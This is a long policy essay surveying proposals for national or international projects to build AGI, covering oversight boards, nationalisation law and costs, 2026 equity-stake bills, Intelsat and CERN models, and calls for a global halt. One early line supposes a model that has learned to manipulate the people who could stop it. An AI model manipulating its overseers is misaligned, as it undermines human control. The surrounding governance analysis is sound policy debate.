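1. Engineers report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever the computing behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a capability on an agreed list. Urgent warnings go through a channel like CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff can also object anonymously, through a representative, to a panel that has to resolve the dispute.
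2. Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run at once. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people. The official who carries out the order has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. The president can order a halt too.
3. Congress sets up a board of civilian experts with the legal power to forbid a large training run or a new use of a model inside the project. Before each major step, the engineers must present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the step is safe, and the board can approve it only by a supermajority.
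4. Auditors check whether the project follows its own rules and whether the rules work. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe before each step, and has no part in deciding whether to take it.
5. An intelligence division tracks China's progress and prepares for crises such as stolen weights, a threat of war, or a coup by people within the project. It stays apart from the builders, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify going faster.
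6. A national laboratory develops ways to check that other countries are keeping to an agreement on AI, for example chips that refuse to run forbidden computations. Without them, neither the United States nor China could safely agree to slow down.
7. The board limits how far the project may use AI to speed up its own research. If AI made development thirty times faster, people might have to do thirty times as much checking to keep up.

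Following these rules would slow the project. Hastings-Woodhouse says nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses would probably be necessary. Pauses suit a project whose purpose is safety. But if Congress had funded the project to beat China, the director would have to report that work had stopped because the engineers could not show the next model was safe.

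The board would be under the most strain. One of her models for it, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, oversees nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. But the Department of Energy only has to respond to that board's recommendations and can reject them. The AGI board, by contrast, would have a binding veto over a project that the president might consider vital to the country's survival. Congress would have to grant that power, and every later president would have to leave it in place.

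In her view, a single project would have one clear advantage over the present arrangement because it could set one standard for when to pause, with no domestic rival to undercut it. But a law could set the same standard for every American company, and could also require audits, protected channels for dissent and a way for staff to stop a training run. The intelligence division and the treaty laboratory belong in government, but the government could run both without training any models.

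### What the law allows

The government could try to buy the companies, take them with compensation, or leave them in private hands and direct their work.

A purchase would need money from Congress and willing sellers, including those who control each company. Anthropic's co-founders together own only about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). But they and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold special shares, so the government could buy every share on the stock market and still not control the company. At OpenAI, it would need the agreement of the foundation that appoints the directors, and at Alphabet and Meta, it would need the founders' agreement.

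If the owners refused, Congress could authorise eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value. The government could take data centres and chips this way, and probably model weights too, since the Supreme Court has recognised trade secrets as property under that amendment. A president could not easily do this without Congress. When Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to keep them running during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

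The Defense Production Act is poorly suited to taking control of AI companies without paying their owners, though Ackerman hopes it would allow this. The act lets the president require companies to accept government contracts for national defence and put them ahead of other work, but it doesn't give the government ownership of the companies, and the government still pays for what it orders. Existing rules also let a company decline an order for something it doesn't normally supply, so a company that had never sold a model without safeguards might argue that it could refuse to supply one.

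The act's power over supplies may matter more. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the president can control how scarce materials, services and facilities are distributed when defence requires it. Read literally, the act would let him direct so many chips and data centres to a government project that no one else could train a frontier model, even though the companies would still exist and keep their shareholders. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without the backing of Congress or the courts.

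### What it would cost

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have recent valuations of their own. Anthropic's offer price of $83 a share valued it at about $1.4 trillion, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). The shares ended their first day at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That price implies a valuation of about $1.6 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November, up from $852 billion in March, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

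For scale, Schneier and Sanders put the research and development budget that Congress oversees at $200 billion a year. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* repeats Aschenbrenner's estimate that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4% of American economic output at their peaks, equivalent to about $100 billion a year today.

| What the money would buy | Approximate amount |
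|---|---|
| All of Anthropic, at its first closing price | $1.6 trillion |
| All of OpenAI, at its November valuation | $1.25 trillion |
| Half of both companies | $1.4 trillion |
| 5% of both companies | $145 billion |
| All federal spending for one year | $7 trillion |
| Federal research and development for one year | $200 billion |
| The Manhattan or Apollo project for one peak year, at today's scale | $100 billion |

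Buying both companies outright would therefore cost about $2.9 trillion, or roughly two-fifths of what the federal government spends in a year. The government already borrows nearly $2 trillion a year, and the purchase would more than double that. DeepMind, Meta and xAI would still compete with the new project. DeepMind shares its chips and data centres with the rest of Google, and xAI belongs to a rocket company that the Pentagon relies on, so the government would struggle to buy either one separately.

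In return, the government would own two valuable businesses, which it could keep running or resell later. This makes the purchase less extravagant than it looks, as long as the businesses keep operating. A secret project might require the government to move the researchers to a guarded site and shut down the products, which would destroy much of the value it had just paid for.

A national project would also take over the companies' costs. According to Interfax-Ukraine, OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding the shares it gives its staff. That implies costs of about $84 billion a year. Anews reports that about $70 billion of Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments fall due within twelve months. Together, these total more than $150 billion a year, about three-quarters of the federal research budget.

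At their third-quarter pace, the two companies would take in about $108 billion a year from sales, which would cover much of that. A project that sold nothing would lose that income, though it would save some of the computing that customers now use.

A takeover would cost the least after a crash, because compensation follows market value. The plan that Schneier and Sanders propose might then cost a small fraction of $2.9 trillion. But Congress would be spending public money on companies that investors had just abandoned, and many voters would call that a bailout. Ackerman met this objection even though he was proposing to pay nothing.

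### Whether the researchers would stay

The government could acquire the weights and the buildings and still fail if the staff left. It can forbid them to take secrets with them, but it can't order them to keep working unless it drafts them.

Schneier and Sanders would have the government pay researchers on civil-service terms and let those who object work elsewhere. The general federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year, while OpenAI alone gave its staff shares worth $2.6 billion in one quarter. A pay cut that large would show which researchers cared most about the mission, but the government might not keep enough people.

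Pay is the easier part of recruiting researchers. Contractors run most of the American national laboratories and can pay more than the civil service does. Under the joint venture that Aschenbrenner expects, researchers might never become government employees. But he also expects them to work at a remote site under constant monitoring, with less freedom to leave. Many AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get a full security clearance. Others object to military work.

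OpenAI's staff forced Altman's return in 2023, which showed that researchers can act together. If the government stopped all other frontier work in the country, researchers would have fewer places to go, though laboratories abroad would want to hire them. In a war, or after a disaster caused by AI, many would probably stay from a sense of duty. In peacetime, it would be harder to keep them if the project began by confiscating their shares.

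### Soft nationalisation, lever by lever

Cost, law and staffing make a sudden takeover unlikely. Soft nationalisation avoids most of these problems because the government can add one power at a time and stop when it has enough.

The government's mildest option is to collect information from developers. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking them to give the government 30 days to review advanced models before release. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, the review is voluntary, and Trump had backed away from a reportedly stronger order a few weeks earlier. Congress could make the review compulsory, or station inspectors inside the companies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants.

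Requiring companies to get permission would give the government much more control. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill, still in committee, that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on certain other advanced models. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to authorise qualifying models before anyone developed or released them. The department could also order companies to disconnect or disable a dangerous system. Those who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could seize the assets involved. Shareholders would still own their companies, but officials would decide which advanced models the companies could build.

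The government can also restrict who buys advanced chips and who uses American AI. It already licenses sales of advanced chips to China, and a January 2026 rule directs part of the proceeds to the Treasury, an estimated 15 to 20% according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Officials could use similar licences to decide which foreign companies may rent American data centres or use the most capable models.

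Government contracts depend on a company's consent, at least at first. A company that wants defence work has to accept vetted staff and secure sites, and it may gradually come to depend on the income. If a company refuses, the US government can turn to the Defense Production Act.

The government can influence companies by owning shares in them. The Intel stake is one of many. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, that the Trump administration holds stakes in roughly 20 private companies, including the mining firm MP Materials. Some are "golden shares", which let the holder veto certain decisions however small its stake. Kim, in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, reports proposals for golden shares that would let governments block AI companies' decisions when public safety is at risk. (The TVA, or Tennessee Valley Authority, is a federal company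 that has produced electricity since the 1930s.) A golden share would cost far less than buying half of Anthropic and might do more for safety, if the official who held it knew which decisions to veto.

The record so far supports the gradual view. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked Aschenbrenner's predictions in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but most of the political ones were not. The developers had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act to start a project. AI advanced roughly as Aschenbrenner expected and the government still didn't take over, which counts against his claim that the project is inevitable. It doesn't refute him, because his dates run to 2028.

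Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, thinks complacency is the greater mistake. He told an interviewer in June that he had spent six months warning other executives that the government would nationalise their companies.

A law creating a national project would give Congress the chance to require a board, an auditor and a right to dissent. If the government instead gains control gradually, through orders, contracts and shares, Congress may never have an occasion to do so, and a president could end up directing much of the work under powers that Congress granted for other purposes.

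### The share proposals of 2026

Public ownership became a serious political idea in the spring and summer of 2026, partly because of OpenAI. Lichtenberg reports that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for some time, and that in April he outlined a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in AI's growth.

On 2 June Senator Sanders announced a far larger version, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. According to 凤凰网's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, the act would impose a 50% tax on stock on AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million. It would also give the government equal representation on each board and the power to block decisions that harmed the public. The proposal envisions paying dividends to the public and funding housing and other needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign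 wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

Altman asked to meet Sanders, and they talked for nearly an hour. People familiar with the conversation told the Associated Press that Altman supported the principle but not the 50%, Hajdari reports. Sanders's spokesman said Altman had not committed to any of the key points, including a stake large enough to give the public decision-making power.

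Trump was more receptive to the government taking equity stakes in AI companies than many Republicans expected. On 5 June he spoke of making the American people partners in the AI revolution and called it "a beautiful thing". Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) reported that OpenAI would donate shares under one version of the idea, and that Anthropic was not taking part.

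In July the Financial Times reported that Altman was suggesting the leading companies each contribute 5% of their equity, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

At the valuations above, a 5% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $425 per American, and a 50% stake about $4,250. Those are one-off sums held in a fund, and the yearly dividend would be much smaller. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profits but almost no say in the companies' decisions. With half the board seats, the government could block a decision but not force one through. This would be something like the public half of Bostrom's double veto, exercised from inside the company.

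Opponents could challenge Sanders's version in court, arguing that it takes property without compensation, or that it is a direct tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population unless it falls on income. A voluntary gift of 5% would avoid both objections, which may be part of its appeal to the companies.

The sharpest objection came from David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, who warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that the United States could beat China and still end up with Chinese-style social control. His warning applies most directly to stakes that come with board seats, because officials inside a company could use its models as well as restrain them. But even a passive 5% stake would give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently and to rescue any that failed.

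Lichtenberg makes a different complaint, that a government stake in companies losing tens of billions of dollars a year amounts to a bailout. That is fair when the government buys its shares, as it did at Intel, but not when it receives them as a tax or a gift.

By December 2026 the idea had spread but made little progress. In late November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to take a stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, though Mint reported no decision and no earlier talks. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* reported that Sanders told the Senate on 2 December that AI was a national emergency. He was still asking Congress to act.

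## The case for an international project, and whether one could be set up

A national project gives every other government a reason to worry. Britain or Japan would have no say in what an American project built and no right to use the result, and China might treat the project as preparation for war. If several states owned the project jointly, no single leader could do as he liked with the finished system. Supporters also hope that a joint project would get far enough ahead of its rivals that its developers could work without rushing. They disagree about which states should belong, how much control the United States should keep, and whether everyone else should have to stop building advanced AI.

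### A laboratory modelled on CERN

CERN's member states, nearly all of them European, each have one vote on its governing council and pay roughly in proportion to national income. The founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

The appeal of a joint AI project is that countries would share the cost. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) traces CERN's origins to the rising price of particle accelerators, which outgrew the budgets of universities and then of small countries. CERN's members have paid for one machine at a time, so they never had to commit to the whole series. A joint AI laboratory could likewise buy one generation of chips, train one model, and then decide whether to pay for the next.

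The cost argument has weakened since Belfield made it. He wrote that a computing cluster costing hundreds of billions of dollars would be one of the largest corporate investments ever, and that a trillion-dollar cluster would probably need a state. Anthropic's commitments alone now approach that sum. Investors may not keep paying for this, but for now governments don't need to pool their money to get frontier AI built, so their reason to contribute would be to gain a share of control over it.

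CERN's openness is also hard to copy, because a frontier model has military uses and anyone who stole its weights could use them immediately. For this reason Belfield avoids the name "CERN for AI", which people have used for everything from a frontier laboratory to a safety research centre. A joint centre that only studied safety could publish freely, but someone else would still be building AGI.

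### A treaty company modelled on Intelsat

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue that people will use AGI mostly for commercial purposes, so a joint business like the satellite organisation Intelsat is a better model for an international project than a physics laboratory or a weapons programme. Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the satellite links they used, and received a return and free access to the technical information. A private American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired manufacturers through competitive contracts.

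Each country's share of the vote depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which the members estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 60.1% of the vote at the start and never less than 50.5%. But on fourteen important questions it needed another 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European state had to agree. For some of these questions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a decision but not block it. In practice, most decisions were unanimous.

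European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but accepted these terms when they realised that they lacked the technology. In return for American control at the start, they got a promise to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself.

The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, especially in developing countries, and because it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries. AT&T favoured medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat used geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler stations. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that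 founding a joint project is also a chance to choose which version of a technology to build.

MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He proposes nine founders. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence as the "Five Eyes": the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, because that would make China less likely to join. The main terms are:

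- The United States gets 52% of the equity and the other eight founders share 15%. Countries in good standing receive 10% free, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries, companies and individuals can buy the remaining 23%, but only countries vote.
- Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can take them alone. Releasing model weights, putting a model into use or choosing the basic values to train into it needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.
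- The project hires one or more existing developers and pays for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt.
- Members ban frontier training outside the project. Other countries are in good standing if they stop too, and they also get cheap access to the models and a promise that the project won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse lose all AI-related trade.
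- Half of the data centres are in the United States, and the leaders of every founding country have access to kill switches. Each founder holds part of the encrypted weights.

On major decisions, the other shareholders could not outvote the United States, because together they have only 48%. But the United States would need the support of five other founders, so any four of them could block it. This requirement protects the other founders better than their percentages do. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% and their shares carried no votes, the United States would hold 52/77 of the remaining votes, or about 67.5%. That would give it a two-thirds majority unless the treaty fixed its vote at 52%.

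MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project had to raise that much and gave away 10% of its equity, the United States would pay about $580 billion, the other founders about $170 billion between them and later investors about $255 billion. India, which has nearly a fifth of the world's people, would get only about 1% of the equity for free. MacAskill admits that having such a small group of founders is unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to get any real international control.

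The kill switches and divided weights are meant to guard against the United States seizing the project once it has AGI. They would have to work against a government with soldiers near half of the data centres and perhaps a copy of the AI.

### One consortium and a ban on everyone else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) focuses on a global moratorium on advanced AI development outside a single international consortium. Member states would jointly support the consortium, share its benefits equitably and enforce the moratorium. Companies could still build narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks.

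*Taking control* (2023) describes a version in which researchers would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. A global compute cap would limit how much computing power anyone else could use to train a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafts the treaty this cap would require.

A cap is easier to enforce on AI than on many dangerous technologies, because frontier training needs many specialised chips. Belfield notes that for many of the steps in making these chips, only one to three companies in the world can do the work, whereas each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to lower the cap repeatedly. Belfield concedes that better algorithms,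 or training spread across many sites, would weaken all plans of this kind.

If the ban held, it would end the race, which no other design is sure to do. It would also leave the world with no second developer to expose the consortium's mistakes or to turn to if its leaders abused their position. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. Governments able to enforce such a ban could also decide to have no project at all, which is closer to what Barnett and Scher recommend in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

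### An American-led partnership

Belfield's own design keeps much more of the present arrangement. He models it on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, through which the United States and its allies developed the F-35. The American government led, Lockheed Martin was the main contractor, and allies joined in three tiers. Countries in higher tiers paid more and received more of the technology, better chances to bid for subcontracts and earlier access to aircraft.

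For AI, the members would be the United States and allied democracies in Europe, East Asia and the Commonwealth, along with the developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. They would start with a pilot, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and using them to train one frontier model under strict testing. If that went well, they would repeat it on a larger scale every year or two. Eventually chipmakers might sell their newest chips to the partnership first or exclusively, and private developers could buy those chips when the partnership moved on to the next generation. Private developers could still legally compete, but they would always be behind.

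Participating countries could use the finished model over the internet, or licensed companies and agencies in each country could hold the model's weights and be subject to inspection. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships it to power stations.

He expects the American government to make the decisions and only notify or consult its partners, because it would not risk being outvoted. The partners' influence would come from what they could withhold and from the threat of leaving. The Netherlands has ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and Taiwan has the chip manufacturer TSMC. Britain and Canada have researchers, and several countries have cheap electricity.

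That threat is strongest at the beginning. Once the United States had the chips, the trained model and the engineers, an ally that left would take little with it. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but Belfield notes that the United States denied them access to the bomb after the war. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkey was a partner whose factories made parts for the aircraft.

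Belfield's better argument for including allies is that it would be hard to keep them all quiet. A president could secretly order a national project to prepare a surprise attack, but could hardly get several governments and a dozen companies to join in without anyone noticing. The partnership would also need to tell its members the timing and size of training runs in advance. It could share some of this information with China, which would then have less reason to fear such an attack.

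### How Belfield ranks the alternatives

Belfield ranks a private, a national and an allied project from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each of seven properties. He calls a project "legitimate" if people widely accept the process as fair and share in the benefits, and "non-adversarial" if there is no harmful race. Misuse here means misuse by whoever runs the project, for example to undermine democracy.

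| Property | Allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Non-adversarial | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Hard to misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of ranks | 10 | 16 | 16 |

The sums in the last row are not Belfield's. Lower is better, so the allied project is well ahead, and the national and private projects tie. Giving one property more weight than the rest breaks the tie. If security counts double, the national project leads the private one 17 to 19. If feasibility counts double, the private project leads 17 to 18. "Non-adversarial" and "peaceful" overlap, and treating them as one property puts the national project ahead 13 to 14.

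The allied project's lead is less fragile, because the private project would catch up only if feasibility counted four times as much as each other property. But adding feasibility to the other ranks is odd, since a project can be safe or peaceful only if someone can set it up. The table supports trying to build an allied partnership but gives little reason to rely on it.

The ranks are Belfield's own judgements, and they don't show how far apart the alternatives are. He says there is no consensus on these questions and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not settle it. Some of his rankings are easy to dispute. For example, he rates the allied project safest partly because he expects it to have a clear lead, but it would lose that lead if its members spent years negotiating while companies carried on.

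MacAskill similarly, though tentatively, considers an international project the most desirable feasible option, mainly because it could slow down at a critical moment and would make it harder for one country to become a dictatorship. His reservations are different. He worries that it would be bureaucratic and make worse decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private development.

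### Spies, delay and rivals outside

Bostrom doubts that a laboratory with staff from all over the world, some of them perhaps under diplomatic protection, could keep its models from being stolen. The obvious precedent is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship who gave Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield replies that several Americans spied for the Soviet Union too, and that the United States already shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with close allies. He would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them.

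This would probably make the project safer from China but less international, because the partners would have to trust American officials about what went on inside. MacAskill proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the countries, though only "if technically feasible", which would protect the partners as well as keep the weights secret. A thief who broke into one country's store would get a useless fragment. But engineers normally need the whole model to run or improve it, so dividing the weights protects a model in storage better than one in use.

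The second worry is delay. Bostrom doubts that an international project could move as fast as a company, and Belfield admits that the F-35 programme is notorious for running late and over budget. Belfield and MacAskill would therefore hire existing companies to do the technical work. That would help with the engineering, but governments would still have to agree about money, membership and when to release a model.

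Delay would do less harm if nobody outside the project could overtake it. Bostrom points out that founding a joint laboratory would not by itself stop companies or powerful states from running their own projects. He also doubts that any version feasible today would bring in enough of the world's chips and researchers to gain a commanding lead. The Soviet Union set up its own satellite system, Intersputnik, in 1971. It stayed small, but a small rival matters more in AI because a stolen or slightly inferior model might still do enormous damage.

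China is the most important of the possible outsiders. MacAskill would encourage it to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse to found the project with it. Belfield thinks a joint American and Chinese project is neither feasible nor desirable because the risk of espionage would be too high. The partnership he proposes would instead keep China from buying or making the chips it needs to compete.

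This is in tension with Belfield's view that the partnership is the most peaceful option. China might worry less about a secret decision by one president, but it would face an alliance of rich democracies that was trying to reach AGI first and had bought up the best chips. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened, and hopes that inspections and shared records would reassure it.

### If governments were willing to do this much

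Bostrom objects more generally that any plan for a world monopoly would require the United States, China and every other capable state to give up their own projects and stop their companies from continuing. He sees little sign that they are willing. If they were, he argues, they might be equally able to agree on another model, such as his own, in which governments would buy shares in one company and let it lead. It would therefore be unfair to compare an international project that has the world's full support with companies that lack it.

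The point is sound, but governments' willingness may depend on what they are agreeing to. Bostrom himself allows that China might close its own projects in favor of an intergovernmental one but not in favor of an American corporation, even if it could own just as many shares. An official partnership would seem more legitimate to many countries. It would also avoid a practical disadvantage of his model, in which the American government would tax the company's profits before foreign shareholders received their part.

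MacAskill works out his treaty in detail because some event might suddenly change what politicians will accept, and they would then have little time to design an institution. Much of Bostrom's model already exists, so it would need less preparation.

### How long the precedents took

| Project | First proposal | Agreement | First operation | Years from proposal to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
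| CERN | 1949 | 1953 | 1957 | 8 |
| Intelsat | 1961 | 1964 | 1965 | 4 |
| ITER | 1985 | 2006 | 2034 (planned) | 49 |
| Baruch Plan | 1946 | None | Never | – |

The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory in December 1949. Twelve states signed the convention to establish CERN in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. The member states were mostly neighbours of similar wealth, none had to give up a competing machine, and nobody expected the results to win a war.

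ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in southern France, is an example of rivals building something together. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed the collaboration to Ronald Reagan in 1985. The United States left in the late 1990s and returned in 2003, and the members argued over the site until 2005. China, India, Russia, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the European Union are now members. They make many of the components separately, so that each country's industry gains experience, and then have to fit them together. Under the schedule announced in 2024, research will begin in 2034.

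Intelsat is an encouraging precedent because it was set up quickly. The United States passed the founding law in August 1962 without consulting other countries, signed the interim agreements two years later and had a satellite in orbit by April 1965. Intelsat achieved global coverage in 1969, eight years after the first public commitment. MacAskill and Hadshar attribute the speed to American urgency, a small group of negotiating partners and the decision to postpone the hardest disagreements. The Americans kept the talks out of the United Nations, partly because they expected the Soviet Union to cause delays.

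It also helped that COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before there was an agreement, and that only the American government could launch one for the West. By contrast, private companies own nearly all AI chips, and American developers depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. Allies could therefore hold out for better terms than Europe got in 1964, which might make the project fairer but delay it. AGI's military uses are also far more important than those of communications satellites, so the United States would have more reason to keep the technology to itself.

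The allied F-35 fighter programme took about twenty years, from the mid-1990s until the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Data centres for an allied AI project can be built much faster. But Belfield writes that the institutions he describes could take years or decades to set up, and the leading companies expect AGI much sooner than that.

The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for a consortium with a worldwide monopoly. In June 1946 the American representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or control all dangerous atomic activity, starting with the uranium mines. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto punishment for them. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

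The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, and would not give up its veto. In December the United Nations commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It got no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Conditions for international control of the atomic bomb were unusually favourable in 1946. Everyone had seen what the bomb could do, and the United States, the only country that had it, was offering to hand it over. The plan failed because the Soviet Union would have had to stop trying to catch up while the Americans still had their bombs. If frontier AI were banned outside an American-led project, China would have to make much the same sacrifice, without an event like Hiroshima to convince its leaders that the danger was real.

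### Where things stood in late 2026

European governments have been more willing to share computers than to build a joint AGI laboratory. Belfield mentions a 2024 report that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, inspired by CERN. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for several very large AI data centres, which it also compared to a CERN for AI. Companies and scientists would use the data centres for their own work, not to build a single model under joint control. The fund is less than a third of what Anthropic alone is due to pay for computing and infrastructure within a year.

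Under other proposals, middle powers (countries with advanced economies but no leading AI developer) would join forces before approaching the United States. MacAskill thinks a small coalition of democracies would get better terms than its members could separately. If the United States refused, the coalition could pool Dutch and East Asian chipmaking, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The model would be Airbus, the joint European aircraft maker, which began selling aircraft in the 1970s and took about thirty years to overtake Boeing in deliveries.

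Belfield calls this very much a second-best alternative. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American forces for protection against China, so they would find it hard to defy the United States on a matter it considers vital. The threat may still be useful if the coalition asks for little. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would still control most decisions, and he thinks the other countries' threats might not have to be very convincing for it to accept the plan.

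The most important talks of 2026 were between the United States and China, and they were about risks, not joint development. In September, the two governments agreed to hold what the White House calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The White House said the two sides would meet by November. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

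Shortly before Trump travelled to Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the US and China would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Both measures would help any later international project, because governments that cannot agree on how to test a model would struggle to enforce a treaty about it. But neither requires a country to reveal its best model or slow its development.

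Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting that year. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and no major operation should begin without a person involved. In the Chinese account, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes, Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

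The understanding is broader but vaguer than the one Joe Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only decisions about nuclear weapons. The written statements from the Shenzhen talks do not mention it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how the other could check compliance.

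The rivalry over chips continued. On 16 November, three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, is still the best China can buy with a licence. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to develop their own chips, and that he thought they were probably many years behind. He called the American developers' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that an alleged Chinese spying scandal had also just led Nvidia's chief executive to resign.

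Trump said in the same period that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. That position rules out a consortium like MAGIC while he holds it, but it might still allow a partnership like the one Belfield describes, in which the United States would make the decisions and its allies would help pay. No government has publicly proposed such a partnership.

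## The view that the choice of builder is the wrong question

The cases for companies, a national project and an international one all assume that somebody should build AGI and that it matters a great deal who does. Some critics reject this because they think superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. Others reject it because they think AI is an ordinary technology, closer to electricity than to the atomic bomb, and that putting one institution in charge of it would do harm.

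### Stopping every builder

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known advocates of a halt, want countries to coordinate globally to stop the race to superintelligence. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states their position. In *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the book's website, they warn politicians against negotiating with developers and say that a plan isn't really a plan if it fails whenever Sam Altman refuses to go along with it.

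Yudkowsky and Soares accept the companies' premise that if one of them stopped, someone else would build advanced AI. If Altman tried to close OpenAI, they write, the company and Microsoft would resist and might replace him. If OpenAI did close, Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek or some other company or nation would carry on. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments must stop every developer, whereas defenders of the companies conclude from the same premise that a careful company should stay in the race.

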